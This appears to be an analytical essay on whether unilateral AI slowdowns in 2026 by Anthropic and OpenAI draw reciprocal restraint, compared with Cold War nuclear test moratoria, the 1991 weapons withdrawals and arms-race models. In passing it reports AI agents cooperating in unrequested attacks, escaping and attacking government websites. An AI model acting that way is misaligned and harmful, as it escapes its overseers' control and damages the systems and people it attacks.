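On 12 September, Amodei (2026) had set out the reasons for Anthropic's delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors. The July incident had also shown that large groups of agents could cooperate in attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for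 alignment.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
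- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In September, Anthropic committed unilaterally to inspection but not to slowing down. A company that admits inspectors gives up some secrecy but can keep training as fast as before, so it leaves little work for a rival to take over. Anthropic still expected to slow down together with other companies, as in its conditional offer of June. The November delay went further because Anthropic gave up time without a promise from anyone else.

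In his second essay, Amodei also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and the pacing of the frontier. The law would hold American rivals to the same limits as Anthropic. As a small first step towards the speed limit, Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

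The effect of the wait depends on how often a company trains a new generation of models. If it does so every six months, 14 extra days make the cycle about 8% longer. If AI-driven research shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it by almost half, and it would double a two-week cycle. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, but the rule still slows a company most when progress is fastest. That slowdown is useful if every company follows the rule, but a company that waits alone would fall behind fastest just when the race seemed closest to being decided, and would then be most tempted to drop the rule.

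### Endorsements and an accord

Support for slowing down came quickly and required little sacrifice. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote a few days before Amodei's first essay that racing forward regardless of the consequences seems absurd to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman responded to the calls for pacing by backing safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping innovation, and warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands. Later in September, he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards for frontier AI.

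On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. They also say OpenAI's September halt came "at a real competitive cost".

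OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Companies can compute the score easily, but they can compare results only if they test on the same text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. The score also doesn't directly measure what a model can do with tools, and agents caused the year's incidents by using tools.

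Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It therefore does not solve the problem of a rival that refuses. OpenAI makes one promise that does not depend on rivals. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Like Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible, this leaves the company to judge when the condition has been met.

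President Trump and six companies had already agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the name Trump wants people to use for AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, it has four layers of oversight, including outside audits, and the White House was considering making it binding. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026).

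Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. If so, Anthropic's main American rivals accepted part of his plan within 17 days of his essay. But they signed at the president's invitation, four days after OpenAI disclosed another escape, and they had their own reasons to reassure the public. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House that people need confidence that the technology works as intended. We can't tell how much Anthropic's example influenced their decision to sign.

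The reported terms also don't require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump also backed building more data centres at the same event, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Outside audits could help with verification later, but an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls will approve a fast developer as readily as a slow one.

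### What rivals did

Embedded evaluation is the most likely case of one company copying another. Anthropic committed to it in September and has since begun working with evaluators. In November OpenAI described its own pilot with outside evaluators. But by then OpenAI had also signed the accord, and after two escapes it had an obvious reason to want outside checks.

There is less evidence that either company slowed down because the other had. Anthropic attributed its summer pauses to its own incidents. OpenAI's September halt began eight days after Amodei's essay, but it also followed an escape, which would presumably have made OpenAI stop anyway. Both companies published on 30 November, and Pachocki had proposed shared limits a week earlier, so OpenAI's proposal was probably not an answer to Anthropic's delay.

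Of the slowdowns, Anthropic's pretraining delay is the most likely to have been a response to a rival's restraint. No incident prompted it, and by November OpenAI had lost 25 days to its two halts. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, observes that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about as much as Anthropic was now choosing to. A company that delays for several weeks falls less far behind if its rival has also lost several weeks. This is what we would expect if restraint by one company is a strategic complement to restraint by the other. But Amodei doesn't mention OpenAI's halts when he explains the delay, and Anthropic might have delayed without them.

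The July incident could also have caused both companies to slow. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. A company that did so would have tightened its security because of what happened at a rival, even if OpenAI had kept training. To separate the effect of the pause from that of the incident, we would need a similar company that knew about the incident but not the pause, and there isn't one.

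Some developers may have sped up, but this would be just as hard to detect. OpenAI set out its plans for releasing Astra on 1 September, between its two halts. The Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Companies prepare such releases for months, so Moonshot's launch three weeks after OpenAI resumed is not evidence that it took advantage of an 11-day halt. A rival that took advantage would probably start a larger training run or hire more researchers, and the resulting model might not appear until 2027.

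The halts were also too short to show clearly whether competitors took over the work. Eleven days is 3% of a year, so even if one competitor had taken over all the work that OpenAI gave up in that time, the effect on that competitor's release dates would be hard to distinguish from ordinary delays caused by late chips or software faults. The lack of any visible surge is therefore compatible with both no displacement and complete displacement. A six-month pause by a leading company would be a much better test, especially if the company announced the start and end dates in advance.

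OpenAI's claim of a competitive disadvantage is plausible but incomplete. In August it reported great cost and delays to its frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. These burdens don't measure how many customers or researchers moved to a competitor. Monitoring also continues after training resumes, so a rival that monitors less could keep an advantage beyond the pauses.

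### Who gains from a slower race

Critics suspected that the companies were asking for rules that would benefit them. In an August newsletter for Fortune, Kahn (2026) discussed David Sacks's charge that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American departments of motor vehicles, which issue driving licences and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. His reply addresses the fear that rules would stop progress, but not the suspicion that they would favour established companies. A firm with billions in revenue can afford auditors and monitoring more easily than a newcomer, and a limit on the most advanced models would tend to keep the current leaders ahead.

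A leader can also slow down more easily than a follower. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August, and it announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. If it was three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it could lose six weeks and still be ahead. The delay is no less useful for being a smaller sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that cares only about profit may slow down, and only a pause by the leader reduces the danger.

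Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether it might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. The delay would then be an ordinary gap between projects. Even if a company really does delay pretraining its next model, it can use the freed chips to improve its current one, which may make up for some of the work it gave up. Calculations of displacement usually count only the work that rivals take over, but they should also count what the company makes up itself.

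Other commenters replied that such a public claim would be risky to fake. Jacob Young expects that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Afterimage thinks that deceiving people now would waste the company's reputation for very little gain, unless superintelligence were only months away. RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they were free to report how Anthropic used its chips during the delay.

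Inside the companies, the more common complaint was that the restraint was too weak. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, said neither his former employer nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's progress encourages rivals to race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could still set an example from second place.

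RogerDearnaley uses a simple calculation to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it first, but only 60% when a competitor does, then stopping would lower the odds of a good outcome by giving the competitor the lead. The two percentages are his guesses, and many people at OpenAI or Google would presumably give their own company the higher one.

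A delay has different effects from a full stop, even under the same guesses. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of being first and the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. A delay that cut its chance of being first to 40% would lower the overall chance to 68%, if nothing else changed. Extra safety work during the delay would make up the loss if it raised Anthropic's own chance of success by five percentage points, from 80% to 85%. If the competitor improved its safety by the same amount in response, two points at each company would be enough. Someone who expects no response from the competitor will therefore require more than twice the safety gain at Anthropic as someone who expects the competitor to match it. If the competitor responded by cutting corners, Anthropic would need to gain more than five points.

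### The offer to China

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ways to restrain China. Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

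A Chinese official could reasonably read this as containment, an attempt to stop China from catching up. The United States would ask China to train more slowly while continuing to deny it the best chips. In return, the United States would slow down too, but it would stay ahead. China would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe but give up its chance of taking the lead. Amodei would keep the chip controls whether or not China slowed down, so China could not gain access to chips by agreeing. The Chinese government was already objecting to the existing controls, so it had little reason to see a call for tighter ones as a neutral safety measure.

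Amodei needs the controls because he cannot count on China's agreement. If Chinese developers carry on while American companies slow down, a shortage of chips limits how far they can catch up. American companies therefore lose less ground by slowing down alone, but the controls may also make China less willing to join them. This drawback matters only to the extent that China might otherwise have agreed.

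The United States could instead offer China more chips in exchange for verified restraint. The controls would then work like a conditional commitment, and China would gain something by slowing down. But China could restart a training run quickly, while the United States could not take back chips it had sold. The United States would therefore have to release chips in small batches, or sell access to computing power that it could cut off.

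The two governments have made progress on something less ambitious. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked government websites in the United States and Australia, and if an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation over the hotline could prevent retaliation. But each government would report incidents in its own country, so neither could use the hotline to confirm that the other had slowed its training, and taking part wouldn't require either to slow down.

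### How much delay the American lead can pay for

Many people in Washington, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, object that slowing down would concede the race. Investors also have a lot of money at stake. In July, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth was in shares. The article also described Chinese open-weight models closing the gap with American ones. It quoted an OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, who compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

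Washington's position may be changing. Lotz notes that the balance of power there is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. One of StanislavKrym's commenters found the timing of Anthropic's delay suspicious because the delay is due to end at about the time the new Congress meets.

The objection that slowing down concedes the race is weak against the slowdowns that have happened. Even if Chinese developers ignored it, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up no more than a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

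It is much stronger against the slowdown Amodei hoped for in September, which would add a year or two before models reach critical capabilities. That extra time is at least as long as the lead he describes. If American companies took it and China kept its present pace, China would reach those capabilities first or at about the same time. Even if China took 12 months to close a six-month gap, as the follower does in Gan's model of two countries, those 12 months would only match the shorter of Amodei's two figures. He would need the chip controls to widen the gap considerably, or China to slow down as well.

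Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the shortfall is larger still, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

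Lifland's plan would test how China reacts, whereas Bessent assumes he already knows. It also requires a much greater sacrifice than anyone has yet made to signal restraint. Beijing could easily see an 11-day halt to repair a test environment as ordinary maintenance, and a six-week delay by one company as a business decision. A national pause would be harder to dismiss, but the United States would give up more with every month of talks. American negotiators would have only the length of their country's lead, six to 12 months, to work out whether China was preparing to slow down or using the talks to catch up.

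## Nuclear test pauses and the arms withdrawals of 1991

Lifland wants the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards. Nuclear powers have several times shown restraint before any treaty required it. The rival power reciprocated within days in 1991, but refused to do so for 19 months in the 1980s. Some of the secret US and Soviet papers are now open, so historians know more about why each government responded as it did than anyone yet knows about AI companies' responses.

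### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, and people around the world came to fear the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the first pause began. At the end of March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt. The United States went on testing through the summer, but agreed to a conference of scientists in Geneva on how to verify a ban. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three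 hurried through more tests in September and October, then stopped.

The Soviet halt put political pressure on Washington, but Eisenhower had wanted a moratorium since at least 1954, when he told advisers that it would put the Russians "on the spot". The scientists' report gave him an answer to officials who said that nobody could verify a ban.

No treaty followed. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. Then France, an American ally that had made no promise to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. France had been working on the bomb for years, so its test was not a reaction to the pause, but it let Moscow argue that the West was still testing. In July 1960 the Soviet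 Union threatened to resume testing if America went ahead with underground research explosions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Bid To Halt Underground Blasts In U.S*. In May 1961 the Soviet Union threatened to resume if France tested again, and France did not test again that summer.

The Soviet Union resumed testing anyway on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*, count 24 atmospheric explosions at that Arctic site alone, with a combined energy of 86.2 megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT). The same number of tests there in 1958 had released 16.2 megatons. The largest bomb, on 30 October 1961, broke windows 900 kilometres away. It released 50 megatons by the official figure and 58 by the one Khalturin and colleagues trust.

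Nobody could have arranged such a series in a few weeks. Khalturin and colleagues report that during the moratorium the Soviet Union built an extensive new test area for explosions of around 100 megatons. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961) reproduces a secret American assessment from the week after the resumption. American intelligence analysts believed that the Soviet Union had been preparing sites for many months as a contingency, and that its leaders made the final decision to resume in late July. The Soviet military wanted to test anti-missile weapons, among other things. Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame, and when it didn't, they had to decide whether to go first. By then they were also confronting the West over Berlin and wanted to look strong.

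Khrushchev gave a similar explanation to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, on 6 September, according to the *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He said the West had answered his proposals on Germany with threats of war, leaving him no choice. He also complained that people appealed to him, but not to the French, to stop testing. He was defending himself to a critic, but his account agrees with the American one about Berlin.

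The United States had also begun to prepare, though later and on a smaller scale. *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* outlined a plan in late July 1961 under which President Kennedy might quietly authorise stand-by preparations for tests no earlier than 1962. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence learned of the Soviet announcement before Moscow broadcast it, which gave the White House time to draft a statement but not to prepare a test series. The United States tested underground on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because Kennedy chose to wait. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

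Neither superpower had exploded a weapon for almost three years before that. There were probably no secret Soviet underground explosions during the moratorium, though American critics had worried about them. The Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* draws on an official Russian list in which the first underground test dates from October 1961, although the list leaves out most experiments smaller than a tonne of TNT. The moratorium's more damaging gap was that it didn't cover preparations, so a country could keep its promise while preparing to gain a lead when it resumed testing. In early 1962, Time reported, Kennedy was insisting that any agreement include inspection of test preparations. A year later, his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) ruled out "again accepting an indefinite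 moratorium".

### Kennedy's offer of June 1963

The two sides kept negotiating a ban on all tests but could not agree on inspections. The Kennedy administration thought eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept only two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". The trade-off between transparency and security that Katzke and Futerman describe was already an obstacle to agreement.

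On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge was conditional, but it took effect immediately, without a Soviet promise. Kennedy gave up little by making it, because both countries had just finished their largest test series ever, including 132.7 megatons at Novaya Zemlya in 1962, and American laboratories could keep testing underground. The Soviet government could easily check that the United States was keeping the pledge, since an explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect.

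Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Voice of America, the US government's radio station. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In early July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States had suggested this ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he had rejected it outright until late spring. The two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech. The treaty required no inspectors on any country's territory because it did not cover underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad.

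France and China refused to sign the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The superpowers moved their tests underground. At Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, the official count rises from none in 1963 to seven in 1964 and 14 in 1966. The treaty did little to limit the number of Soviet tests, as 494 of the 715 in the official list came after it. But more than four-fifths of the energy from Soviet testing had already been released. According to figures from the Federation of American Scientists, tests after 1963 accounted for only 38 of 285.4 megatons. The fallout from the superpowers' atmospheric tests also ended with the treaty.

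### Osgood's strategy and the "Kennedy experiment"

The psychologist Charles Osgood had recently proposed a method for this kind of opening, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. A country using GRIT announces a small conciliatory step in advance, explains that it is part of a wider effort to reduce tension, and carries it out on schedule whatever the rival has said. It invites the rival to reply with a step of its own choosing. If the rival does not reply, the country keeps taking small steps for a while to give the rival time to see that the first was not a trick. If the rival does reply, the next steps can be larger.

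Osgood's method requires every step to leave the country able to retaliate against a nuclear attack, so that misjudging the rival isn't fatal. The first steps are therefore unilateral commitments, and only the larger ones depend on what the rival does. Two sides that each offer to stop if the other does can wait forever, and the method is meant to prevent this by having one side start with something it can safely give up.

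In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted the events of 1963 as a trial of this approach. He pointed to small exchanges after the speech, such as the Soviet Union dropping its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen and the United States dropping its objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation. The exchanges slowed in the autumn. Etzioni thought the initiatives had worked faster than the governments were ready for, and he attributed the slowdown to the American administration's view that public hopes were too high, West German objections and the approaching election year. According to an essay from the Belfer Center, Kennedy knew Osgood's book, so a direct influence is possible.

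Others think the thaw had different causes. A writer in The New York Review of Books doubted that the treaty would have been possible without the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev also wanted a test ban because it would isolate China, which was quarrelling with him and about to build its own bomb.

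The history of the limited ban supports these critics, since Khrushchev had turned down much the same offer before the Cuban missile crisis. If conciliatory gestures were enough, Kennedy's postponement of underground tests in January 1963 might have had more effect. But Khrushchev kept refusing the limited ban for about seven months after the crisis, so it can't be the whole explanation either. In the few weeks when he changed his mind, the leaders also exchanged secret messages, Kennedy gave his speech and the dispute with China worsened. We can't separate the effects of these causes using one case.

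From the 1960s onwards, several psychologists ran laboratory experiments that varied the strategy and kept everything else the same. Volunteers usually played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenter had fixed in advance. Svenn Lindskold reviewed this work in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978 and found that it broadly supported Osgood. People cooperated more with an opponent who announced cooperative moves and then made them. In an experiment that Lindskold and Michael Collins published the same year, GRIT produced more cooperation than copying the other player's last move.

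The volunteers were mostly students playing for small stakes, with no generals or allies to satisfy. The games were also designed so that both players would do better by cooperating than by fighting, so the experiments couldn't show what GRIT achieves against a rival who doesn't want mutual cooperation.

### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, initially for five months. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt repeatedly when it did not, but he kept the whole Soviet arsenal. This was close to what Osgood recommended, though Gorbachev repeated one large step instead of taking several small, varied ones.

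President Reagan refused at once. He said in August 1985 that the United States lagged behind the Soviet Union in perfecting advanced weapons and would join a permanent ban only after catching up (NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*). He offered instead to let a Soviet team watch an American test in Nevada. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported two further American reasons: compliance was difficult to verify, and officials wanted tests for Reagan's planned missile defence. In December 1985, the White House also recalled that the Soviet Union had broken the earlier moratorium in 1961 with some 40 explosions, and concluded that moratoria could not be relied on for security (Reagan Library, 1985).

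Small tests made a ban harder to verify. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's summary lists two explosions at Semipalatinsk in July 1985, weeks before the halt, that Western seismic networks did not detect and document in the open literature. But Time reported that Gorbachev offered in December 1985 to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt, and in July 1986 he let a group of private American scientists set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. The Reagan administration kept testing. Its other reasons would have applied even with perfect verification, because a test ban holds back a government that wants to develop new warheads even if every other country complies.

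Time also called the freeze "rather self-serving". The Soviet Union would have given up little if it had rushed through its tests before the halt, but the official count does not suggest that it did. Semipalatinsk had 14 tests in 1983, 14 in 1984 and eight in the seven months of 1985 before the halt, almost exactly the same rate. At that rate, the Soviet Union gave up about 20 tests there. It did not make up many of them afterwards, with 16 tests in 1987 and 12 in 1988.

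In December 1986 the Soviet Union said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February. The fixed-rival assumption was roughly correct for the 19 months of the pause, since the United States carried on with its planned tests. The offer of inspectors may have had a slower effect. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 both ratified a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons.

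### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers and 450 long-range missiles off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an answer.

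Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days later. He promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, to remove tactical weapons from ships and submarines, and to take bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert. He also promised a one-year halt to nuclear tests, and the US Congress followed in 1992 with a nine-month halt. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended the promises on tactical weapons in January 1992.

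Gorbachev could reply this quickly because both governments already wanted the result. Bush's measures took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), so Bush was partly answering Gorbachev as well as inviting a response. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes the American motives. A study for General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, which was expensive and unreliable and had lost most of its purpose as conventional weapons became more accurate. The Pentagon's policy staff strongly opposed the recommendation. Then, in August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and Bush became convinced that Soviet instability was a serious threat. The Soviet government also worried about having thousands of small warheads in a country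 that might break up.

The promises included no provisions for verification. Foreign governments could see some of the withdrawals, such as the removal of Soviet tactical weapons from Ukraine and Belarus by mid-1992, but not the destruction of warheads. In 2004 the US official Stephen Rademaker said that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments, which Russia denied. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they never knew how many weapons there were in 1991. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile of tactical warheads that year range from 12,000 to almost 22,000. More recent American estimates give Russia up to about 2,000, so even by the lowest 1991 estimate more than four-fifths are gone, though Russia would have retired many of them anyway as they aged.

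| First move | What the first mover gave up | Could the rival see compliance? | Did the rival want the same outcome? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Tests, just after a series had ended | Yes in the air, not reliably for small underground tests, and not for preparations | Eisenhower did, but his military and weapons officials did not | A joint pause after seven months, which the Soviet Union ended in 1961 |
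| Kennedy's pledge, June 1963 | Atmospheric tests, just after a series had ended | Yes | Yes, apart from inspections | A treaty after eight weeks |
| Soviet test halt, August 1985 | About 20 tests at the main site | Yes for large tests, not reliably for small ones | No | None in 19 months |
| American withdrawals, September 1991 | Short-range weapons of declining military value | Partly for withdrawal, not for destruction | Yes | Similar promises after eight days |

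Gorbachev's 1985 halt probably required the largest sacrifice of any of the test pauses, but it led to no matching halt. The withdrawals of 1991 drew the quickest response, even though they were the hardest to verify. In these cases, a shared aim predicts a rival's response better than the size of the sacrifice or the ease of verification does.

### Did the Soviets build whatever America did?

Harold Brown, US Secretary of Defense from 1977 to 1981, gave sceptics of restraint their best-known line. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that favours a strong nuclear force, quotes it as "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) gives a slightly different version, in which the Soviets build up when America slows down. An officer interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* remembered Brown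 saying that when America cut, the Soviets "built even more".

In the first two versions the Soviet Union is a fixed rival, so American cuts would neither win Soviet cuts nor provoke extra building. In the officer's version the Soviet Union speeds up when America slows down, so displacement is positive and restraint backfires. The officer's figures fit either reading. He said the United States had stopped at 1,000 long-range land-based missiles and about 40 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600 and 62. A country that was behind and wanted to catch up would have done this whether or not its rival had stopped. The United States also hadn't stopped entirely, since from 1970 it was fitting several warheads to each of many missiles.

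In 1961, Khrushchev had made the same complaint as Brown, with the sides reversed. He told Nehru that the Soviet Union had cut its forces unilaterally, and that the West had mocked it and raised its military budgets.

In a longer paper from the same year, the National Institute for Public Policy goes further than Brown and denies that other countries have ever matched American nuclear restraint. The limited test ban and the withdrawals of 1991 are hard to reconcile with that claim. Biological weapons are a better example for the sceptics, though not one of nuclear restraint. When the United States ended its biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union responded by secretly expanding its own.

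Economists and political scientists have tested the idea with spending figures. Many began from equations that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson devised to describe arms races:

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *x* is one country's military spending and *y* is its rival's. *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, *a* measures how much the burden of its own spending holds it back, and *g* stands for grievances and ambitions unrelated to the rival's budget. If *k* is 0.1 and the rival spends $10 billion less, the country's spending rises by $1 billion less over the next year than it otherwise would. If Brown was right that the Soviet Union built at its own pace, the Soviet *k* should be close to zero.

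Researchers have often found that neither superpower's military spending closely followed the other's. An article in War on the Rocks that opposes blaming America for arms races says the best-informed Cold War studies found no tight link between action and reaction. In a 1981 study of American, Soviet and Chinese military spending, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward found little support for Richardson's model of arms races and thought domestic politics and economics explained budgets better. A country's spending last year usually predicts this year's well, so knowing its rival's budget adds little.

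However, a low *k* is weaker evidence than it looks. John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that each superpower anticipated the other's plans instead of waiting to see its budget. If the United States expects a Soviet increase and raises its own spending in the same year, a study that looks for a delayed response will miss the reaction. The Soviet figures are also unreliable. Researchers did not trust the military budget that the Soviet Union published, so they relied on American intelligence estimates. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence. Total spending can also hide reactions in particular weapons, such as a new missile built to defeat a new defence.

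Later CIA estimates also complicate Brown's remark. In 1983 the agency concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, at most half the earlier rate, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all. Soviet forces were still expanding when Brown was in office, but more slowly than he knew. The CIA attributed the slowdown largely to economic and industrial problems, and Soviet spending did not surge when Reagan sharply raised the American budget in the early 1980s. On those figures, Soviet spending depended largely on conditions at home, and neither American increases nor American cuts would have changed it much.

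## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet response

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and within about two years the Soviet Union had approved a huge secret expansion of its own. The Soviet programme was already four decades old, and historians still disagree about why it grew, so the timing alone does not show that American restraint backfired.

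### What Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy its stocks. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* confined American work to defence, such as immunisation. Researchers could still study offensive aspects where necessary to design defences, and an outsider would find such work hard to tell from weapons research. In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

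Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that the Pentagon had wanted to keep biological weapons to match Soviet ones. But a six-month review by the National Security Council found that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Their effects were hard to predict or control, and American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The New York Review of Books reports that the biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued, in a memorandum to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, that an American programme would develop technology that other countries could copy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon may also have wanted to persuade poorer countries that these weapons were not worth the effort, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale.

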